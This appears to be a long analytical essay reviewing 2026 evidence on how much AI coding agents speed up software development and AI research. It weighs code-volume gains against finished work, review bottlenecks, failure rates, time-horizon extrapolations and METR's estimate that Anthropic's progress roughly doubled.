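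The study compared how each firm changed after adopting AI with how other firms changed over the same months. Suppose a firm adopts agents in March and goes from 100 to 120 finished issues a month, while similar firms without agents go from 100 to 108. The estimated effect is 12 issues a month, because the adopter would presumably have gained the other 8 anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" when firms adopt at different times.

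The design assumes that, without agents, adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, but a firm may also buy agents because it is about to start an ambitious project, which would overstate their benefit, or because its projects are late, which would understate it.

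| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
| Finished issues | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant, and at most 12% |
| Finished projects or features | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

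Finished work may have increased even though the results show no significant rise. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, the earlier formula gives an overall speedup of 1.07. A 7% rise in finished issues is within the limit of 12%, so these firms may have gained the predicted 7% or nothing. The results do contradict the expectation that finished software would increase at the same rate as code.

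A firm could also use faster coding to produce the same software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If finished issues had risen by the full 12% while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, each engineer would be finishing 1.12 / 0.862 = 1.30 times as many issues. Both extremes at once are unlikely, but the study's estimates leave a wider range of possible changes in output per engineer than in output per firm.

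After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is the best evidence that review is the obstacle to shipping more software. If firms had run out of useful things to build, there would be no obvious reason for reviews to get slower.

The researchers' method of dating adoption probably makes all the effects look smaller. In a related post about coding assistants, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from when a firm began using a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. Some engineers will have used AI on personal accounts before then, and others will have ignored it afterward. But this should affect code and finished issues alike, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

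### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 individual developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Matching developers within the same year would have been risky because those who show no sign of using AI may be using it privately. But when the comparison spans two years, anything else that changed between them can look like an effect of AI. The two groups followed similar paths in the weeks before adoption, which is reassuring.

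These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For agents that work alone, the figures include only what the agents produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
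| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Agents tend to write wordy code, which explains part of the enormous rise in lines but not why pull requests rose more than releases. With autocomplete, most of the gain disappeared before developers opened a pull request, and little more was lost after that. Supervised agents produced a large gain in pull requests, but most of it disappeared in later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward the end of the development process as the tools improve.

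The totals given earlier, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are sums of the rows in this table. Nobody measured either figure on a single group of developers. The commit total includes 34 percentage points from agents that work alone, while the release total includes no separate contribution from them because they can't issue releases. Without these agents, the increases are about 145% for commits and 30% for releases, which is still a very large gap.

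The percentages also give heavy weight to people who code little. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. The 62% figure is a better guide for a firm that employs full-time programmers.

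People often adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted it. Even if timing explained that entire rise, most of the 109% increase for supervised agents would remain. The estimate for releases is less certain. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code but only 0.2% among adopters of Codex (with a standard error of 4.3), and it is unclear from the study whether the tools or their users account for the difference.

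### The elasticity of substitution

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution to describe how strongly later steps hold back a gain in coding. The elasticity measures how easily a producer can use more of one input in place of another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. At higher values, a plentiful input can more easily make up for a scarce one.

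Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. Each step in their model combines the output of the previous step with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the step's own output grows by the factor

[*w* · *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *w*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity, and *w* is the weight of the earlier output. An elasticity of 0.25 makes *ρ* equal to −3.

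Suppose, using invented weights, that AI-assisted code and human effort count equally, so *w* = 0.5, and that the amount of code rises by 180%, so *A* = 2.8. Then *A*^−3 is 0.046, the bracket is 0.523, and output rises by 24%, since 0.523^(−1/3) = 1.24. If AI could produce unlimited code, the first term would fall to zero and output would rise by 26%, the maximum possible, since 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26.

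The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Rise in output with 180% more code | Rise with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the model gives the same formula as the earlier arithmetic of slow steps. An elasticity of 0.25 is more pessimistic. With a weight of 30% on coding, unlimited code would raise output by 13% at that elasticity, compared with 43% at 0.5. The earlier arithmetic let people use saved time on other steps, while the model keeps their effort at each step fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that real developers would shift their effort.

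The fitted weight is about 0.75, not 0.5, and the model applies it five times on the way from lines of code to releases. The researchers used only the autocomplete results for the fit, because autocomplete affects just the writing of code. Starting from the 228% rise in lines, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Measured rise with autocomplete | Rise in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
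| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The fit is decent, but matching only five results with two adjustable numbers isn't a demanding test. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and the exercise suggestive.

The fitted model gives only a 9% rise in releases even with unlimited code, hardly more than autocomplete achieved. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is roughly right, they must already be helping with steps beyond writing code, such as putting together pull requests. The low elasticity limits the gain from better coding alone, but it would limit AI's overall effect on software only if agents never did more of the later work.

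### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra releases show up in app stores.

| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April) |
| Google Play Store | About 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 (middle of the year) |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 (middle of the year) |

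The number of new apps on Google Play had been declining for years before it recovered. Growth on the Chrome Web Store started in 2024, before agents were in common use. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no acceleration.

The extra apps did not raise the total use of new apps. The researchers could not observe downloads on Apple's store, so they counted ratings instead. The share of new apps there with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the extra apps mostly fail to reach users.

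However, the number of successful apps can rise even as the share that fail increases. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. The flat total is therefore stronger evidence. It could mean that the extra apps are worse, or that people have limited attention for new apps. Either way, it provides little evidence about software that firms write for their own use, because that software never appears in an app store.

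### More changes and more failures

Shipping more changes is worth less if more of them go wrong. DORA, the research program on software delivery, measures both throughput and instability. The throughput measures include how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users. The instability measures include how many releases fail and, as the analyst firm RedMonk explains, how many unplanned releases a team has to make.

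In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. *AI Impact Brief* attributes this to larger changes, which are riskier to release even when the code is good. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in the following year's survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but often still with lower stability. Harvey told TechTarget this was unsurprising because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

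These are correlations among survey answers, mostly about tools older than agents. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) reports that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never used an agent. Google has since stopped running the annual survey, so there is no comparable result for 2026.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) quotes three figures from DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI: 242% more incidents per pull request, almost 60% more incidents a month, and a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of changes that fail. The first two can't describe the same teams unless the number of monthly pull requests fell by more than half, so they probably come from different data.

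The failure rate rises from 5% to 6% and applies to more changes, so the number of failures grows faster than the rate. A team that used to release 100 changes a month and now releases 130 would go from 5 failures to 7.8, which is 56% more. The team's net gain depends on how much work each failure takes to repair. If repairing one takes as much work as five ordinary changes, net output rises from 75 changes to 91. If it takes as much as ten, net output rises only from 50 to 52.

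CircleCI's data come from 28 million automated builds and tests it ran for other companies, not from a survey. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* reports that average activity rose 59% in a year, with most of the increase in the top 5% of teams. At the median team, activity on feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare changes, grew by 15%. Activity on the main version of the code was flat or falling, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. This pattern is consistent with developers starting more changes than they could finish.

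### Reasons the gain may be larger than measured

Optimists can reply that adoption is too recent for these studies to capture the full benefit. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggests that gains may need time to accumulate before they show up in what a firm delivers, and the argument about electric motors and factory layouts gives a reason why. But DORA's 2026 report describes a productivity dip of only one to three months, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Demirer and colleagues measured their effects five to seven months after adoption, when a dip that short would be over.

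The studies also combine agents of very different ability. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, only four months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues found that, among people who started using Claude Code as soon as it was available, the effect on commits declined and levelled off under earlier models, then rose sharply with Opus 4.5. They attribute the rise more to better models than to practice, because early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, had no such rise. This supports the optimists, but nobody has shown the same jump in finished issues or releases.

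A count of finished issues could also miss changes in the size or quality of the work. Teams might take on bigger issues, and Jellyfish had earlier found that pull requests written with AI contain 18% more code on average. Chen and Stratton tested whether issues had grown by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed. This check should detect bigger issues, but it could easily miss better documentation or more thorough tests on an issue of the same size. Jellyfish adds that many firms use AI mainly for low-risk work such as old bugs, so the work they finish may not yet be what their customers most want.

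### Whether firms can speed up review

Review will remain the bottleneck only if people have to keep doing most of it. Meta has automated part of it with RADAR, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). RADAR first determines who or what wrote a change and whether it is eligible for automatic review. It then estimates the risk, has a language model review the code, and runs fixed checks before merging. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them.

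Meta had to undo the changes RADAR let through a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. This shows that a large company can let many changes through without waiting for a person and without an obvious loss of safety. RADAR deliberately selects low-risk changes, so the lower rates don't show that it reviews better than people do.

Automating reviews of low-risk changes may increase review capacity less than the number of such changes suggests, because each takes less time to review. If low-risk changes make up 60% of a team's changes but only 20% of its review time, automating all of their reviews lets the same reviewers handle 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many changes. To free much more time, firms would have to automate the difficult reviews, at which AI is weaker. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) finds that existing AI reviewers comment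 too much on style and too little on correctness and security. It proposes a reviewer that focuses on serious problems, so this weakness may not last.

The difficulty also varies with the software. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can release nearly everything an agent writes and fix it later, while the team can lose customers by carelessly approving one change.

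Steps other than review can also slow a team down. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows the team down anymore, but that verification, review and security do. Fung also mentioned the systems that automatically build and test each change. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify had to rework its testing, monitoring and procedures for undoing changes after the number of changes it merged each month more than doubled.

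Coelho's article quotes Anthropic as saying it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Git, the standard system for recording changes, could not handle the volume, so Anthropic replaced it with its own system. A twelvefold rise in four months is strong evidence that a determined firm can remove the limits on how many changes it merges. But these figures don't measure how carefully anyone checked the changes or what they were worth to users. Jennifer Riggins, the journalist interviewed in the article, asked what all the changes were for.

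### Signs that the bottleneck is easing

A firm can merge more changes by checking them less, so more merges alone would not show that software development has sped up. Faster reviews are a good sign only if the share of changes that fail or have to be undone stays the same or falls.

If the bottleneck is easing, finished work should also increase at a rate closer to that of code. With supervised agents, releases rose by 20% and pull requests by 65%, or about 0.3 percentage points of releases for each point of pull requests. That ratio should be higher for people who adopted agents in late 2026. Repeating Chen and Stratton's study on the same cohort of firms would provide another test. A rise of more than 12% in finished issues, without a fall in the issues' predicted length, would be outside the range that fits the study's present data.

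Researchers could also test directly whether review limits output. A firm could give an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams while all teams keep the same coding agents. If the teams with the AI reviewer finish more issues without more incidents, review was holding them back. If their reviews get faster but they finish no more issues than before, the limit is somewhere else, perhaps in deciding what to build.

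## Whether a speedup can be dated for a particular setting

A firm whose reviewers can keep up with its agents may still not know when those agents will be good enough for its work. The date depends on how fast agents improve and on how hard the firm's tasks are for them compared with benchmark tasks. Modest differences in either can move the date by a year or more.

### Why the dates spread

In February 2026, the best agent completed one-hour benchmark tasks about 80% of the time. Suppose a team wants the same success rate on its own eight-hour tasks. If those are as easy for agents as benchmark tasks of the same length, the 80% horizon has to grow from one hour to eight, which takes log₂(8) = 3 doublings. But if the team's work depends on unwritten rules and a large old code base, its eight-hour tasks may be as hard for agents as benchmark tasks four times as long. The horizon then has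 to reach 32 hours, which takes log₂(32) = 5 doublings.

METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months. After METR revised its task suite in January, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 12 / log₂(10) = 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of companies' computing spending. Press reports in November still gave 3.6 months, but a team planning in February could not have known which rate would continue.

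| The team's 8-hour tasks are as hard as benchmark tasks of | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| 32 hours | 5 | 18 | 35 |
| 264 hours | 8 | 29 | 56 |

The last row uses the factor of 33 that Naam found between METR-style horizons and OpenAI's figure for its internal work. Even without the first and last rows, the date ranges from 11 to 35 months after February 2026, or from the end of 2026 to early 2029.

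A team that requires a 90% success rate instead of 80% would wait another 7 to 14 months. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a task has to be about a quarter as long for the success rate to rise from 80% to 90%, so the length of task that agents can handle would have to double two more times.

These dates also leave out the time adoption takes. If security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take nine months and the firm starts them only when agents are ready, the range becomes 20 to 44 months. Starting early avoids the delay, but the firm may then reorganize around tools that don't yet work on its tasks.

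### Crossing dates in a published extrapolation

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) extended METR's trend to estimate when agents would be able to complete tasks of a given length. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of leading models' 50% and 80% horizons, once using data from 2019 onward and once from 2023 onward, and left out models with horizons above METR's 16-hour limit. They then extended each line to a workday (8 hours), workweek (40), workmonth (167) and workyear (2,000), and resampled the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. In their fit from 2023 onward, the 50% horizon doubled every 129 days, with an interval of 102 to 154 days.

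A simpler calculation shows how the uncertainty grows the further one extrapolates. It starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that Malo and colleagues give for a model released in April 2026, and assumes this horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon.

| Task length at 80% success | Doubling every 102 days | Every 129 days | Every 154 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | August 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
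| 40 hours | April 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |
| 167 hours | November 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | November 2028 | July 2029 | March 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date for a day's work by less than three months and the date for a year's work by 16 months. For near dates, the starting point matters more. The April model's 80% horizon was almost three times as long as that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. A team that needed three doublings in February needed log₂(8 / 3.1) = 1.4 in April. That release brought the team's date forward by about four months at 3.6 months per doubling, and by about nine months at seven months per doubling.

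Malo and colleagues note that their ranges reflect variation among the models but not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. They also stress that a crossing date is not a forecast of when customers will replace the products they buy. A customer gains from building software only if the cost of writing, verifying, hosting and maintaining it, plus the expected cost of failures, is less than the cost of buying it. Better agents make the writing cheaper. Whether they also reduce the other costs is unclear and may depend on how well the customer can check the result.

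Companies' software purchases have changed much less than agents' abilities. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organization had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the software with agents. Yet packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. National statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not count any extra software that the same staff produced.

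### Rewrites, robots and large companies

Some of the most striking speedups of 2026 came from rewriting existing programs in another language. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of the language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If so, it was 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast in calendar time, and the speedup in hours of human work was larger.

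Both projects started with a working program and strong tests. The agents could keep correcting the new code until it behaved like the old code, and nobody had to decide what the program should do.

In the Craft suite, which Malo and colleagues studied, agents wrote code just as quickly for programs that didn't exist yet. Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, its developers started 12 open-source applications meant to do the work of products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. After 12 days of public development, the suite had 2.6 million lines of Rust and almost 31,000 test functions, and at least 61% of the commits credited an AI as co-author. The project's roadmaps listed nine of the applications as alpha versions and three as pre-alpha, and rated the median application 50% ready for real work. The developers presumably had no access to Adobe's or Microsoft's tests, so passing thousands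 of new tests showed much less than passing Bun's tests did.

All three are showcase projects, and people seldom write about rewrites they abandoned. GitHub might never have paid for this rewrite at the old price, in which case part of it was a "Cadillac task" in METR's sense. The three projects show that very large speedups are possible in such settings, but not how often firms get them.

The robotics company in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* had few of these advantages. Its engineers program industrial robots in a specialized language, RAPID, and check the movements by eye in a simulator. They missed that visual feedback when they used the agent. The company's customers don't let it send their data to cloud models, so the researchers ran Claude Code with an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, on a server with a single graphics processor. A firm under such rules gets each new capability only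 when an open model has it and the firm can run that model. The agent raised productivity only in generating highly repetitive code for the movements between every pair of positions on a list.

The engineers produced better solutions with the agent on the second day of the trial, eight weeks after the first, especially in following the company's programming standards. For the first day, the researchers had prepared special commands for common operations, but the engineers did not use them as intended. For the second, the researchers set up the agent to consult the RAPID manual, the task descriptions and a set of coding rules automatically. The engineers had also had eight weeks to practice, so the trial can't separate the effect of practice from that of the new setup. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots, but there were only four engineers, so one person could have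 produced that result.

Developers at large companies often have strong models but don't hand over whole tasks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. These developers set rules before prompting an agent, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite field observations of experienced developers steering and editing an agent's work step by step, because they considered code produced in one go unreliable. A team that works like this won't benefit much from a longer time horizon until its developers trust agents with longer tasks. Some of the interviewed developers saved time by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because maintainers would reject about half of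 agent-written code that passes tests.

### Anthropic's progress

If better agents bring early gains anywhere, it should be at the companies that make them, whose staff can use new models before anyone else. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed relies publicly on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

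| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's released models could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included, so someone watching only product launches could have missed it.

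METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents had already improved fastest.

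Readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR accepted no payment, and disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. From the public estimates alone, readers can be fairly sure that progress sped up, but not that it doubled.

Anthropic itself has had trouble dating the change:

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
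| April 2026 | Anthropic | "Well short" of a sustained doubling of progress due to AI |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, in public | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, in its stock-market filing | It "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| November 2026 | Cotra | Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold already |

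The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report was less certain than the public one. The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and it described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

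A company with unusually detailed data about its own work, and outsiders who saw much of that data, disagreed by at least several months about when a twofold change had happened. Forecasting the change was even harder. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much faster the researchers work

Doubling a company's progress takes more than doubling its researchers' speed. In July, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers' speed using a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

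Kwa's simplest model treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does:

output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that was half and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. The result hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other:

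| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers move their time to other work as coding gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, and the time this frees for other work makes up for the low value of the extra code. When the two are easy to substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller coding speedup is enough to produce that much code. At a factor of about eight, these effects almost cancel.

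Kwa finds the top row implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for software development, but their number describes something different, which is how human effort at each later step combines with the output of the step before. Still, someone who believes that extra code is of little use without more of the other work could reverse Kwa's reasoning and conclude that Anthropic's researchers are writing far more code than helps them.

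Kwa takes this possibility seriously. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4. Some of the extra code also goes into "Cadillac tasks", such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. The next table applies Kwa's simplest formula to smaller increases and varies the share of time spent coding, which Kwa keeps at 50%.

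| Increase in useful code | 30% of time on coding | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times, allowing for wordier code | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.2 times, if half of the rest is also useless | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. The eightfold figure alone could mean anything from a modest gain to a very large one, depending largely on what the code is worth.

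Kwa converts researchers' speed into overall progress using a formula from Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress is proportional to labor speed raised to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. If researchers worked 2.83 times as fast, progress would be 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would take a researcher speedup of 3.5.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a much higher figure by working backward from METR's result. Models get better through more training compute and better methods. Since AI has not made training compute grow faster, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research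 goes faster, so Cotra suggests that a labor speedup of about 10 times may be necessary by now, though she calls this very uncertain.

The same doubling of progress therefore implies that researchers work 3.5 to 10 times as fast, depending on the formula. Neither figure applies directly to an ordinary software firm. It seldom waits for expensive experiments, which should help it, but it lacks Anthropic's unreleased models and probably uses far less AI per employee.

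### What staff surveys add

In March 2026, the median respondent to a survey of Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output, according to Kwa. By November, informal reports put the gain from the company's internal models at about twelvefold, according to Cotra, who notes that this fits her own estimate well.

The March figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assessment a month later. If a fourfold increase in output meant that researchers worked four times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would make progress 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast, but Anthropic's April assessment was "well short" of a doubling. Either the formula overstates the gain, or the staff overestimated their output, or they were describing something other than speed.

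METR had already criticized how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier survey as evidence that AI was not yet automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for it. Poor survey methods can therefore make AI's effect on research look too small as well as too large.

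Knowing about these problems may change people's answers. In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party survey and interview employees and managers, and that Anthropic define precisely what it thinks has sped up.

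### Google DeepMind's different experience

In October, while METR was finishing its work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

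The two companies build models of broadly similar ability and both have AI write most of their code, so neither fact is enough to predict a speedup. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since the indexes differ and METR's estimate for Anthropic is lower when it includes other developers' models. The companies may also use agents differently or have different bottlenecks.

A few weeks later, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026). The situation may have changed since the October report. The two statements could also both be true if other sources of progress were declining, because AI's help could then account for much of the recent gain while the overall pace stayed the same.

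A laboratory's managers can also decide to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. A trend in agents' abilities does not show whether companies will follow that advice.

### Which features of a setting predict an early gain

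The best-supported predictor of which settings will speed up first is a reliable automatic check that exists before the work starts. The rewrites had one, while the Craft suite and the robot programs mostly did not. Greenblatt's projects and Anthropic's faster progress on well-specified tasks also fit this pattern. The evidence is good, though the rewrites are hand-picked successes, and none of it shows when a particular setting will speed up.

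Access to the strongest models probably matters too. Demirer and colleagues saw output jump among Claude Code users when Claude Opus 4.5 was released. The case for training and a well-configured agent is weaker because it depends heavily on much narrower evidence, a robotics trial with four engineers, but a firm can act on it cheaply.

Control over the steps after coding also seems to help. At GitHub, one engineer could complete most of a rewrite, and Anthropic replaced the system it used to merge code. By contrast, reviews got slower at the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied. But firms that can reorganize easily may differ in other ways, such as having better engineers or fewer legal duties, and no experiment has separated these causes.

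Developers who know their code very well may see a speedup later than newcomers to a codebase, because they already work faster and an agent has to beat that speed. METR's first trial supports this, but in the second, returning developers appeared to gain more than newly recruited ones, whose projects were smaller and younger. Familiarity with the code is therefore a poor basis for forecasting when a speedup will come.

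A team can replace some of this guesswork with a test on its own work. Suppose it gives an agent 50 eight-hour tasks that its developers have already finished, and 30 of the results are usable, a success rate of 60%. With the slope of the hypothetical agent described earlier, reaching 80% would take 1.8 more doublings, or 7 to 13 months. Because 50 tasks is a small sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so reaching 80% could take 0.7 to 2.9 doublings, or 2 to 20 months. Repeating the test with each new model would show how fast agents are improving on that team's tasks, so the team would no longer have to rely on METR's doubling time.
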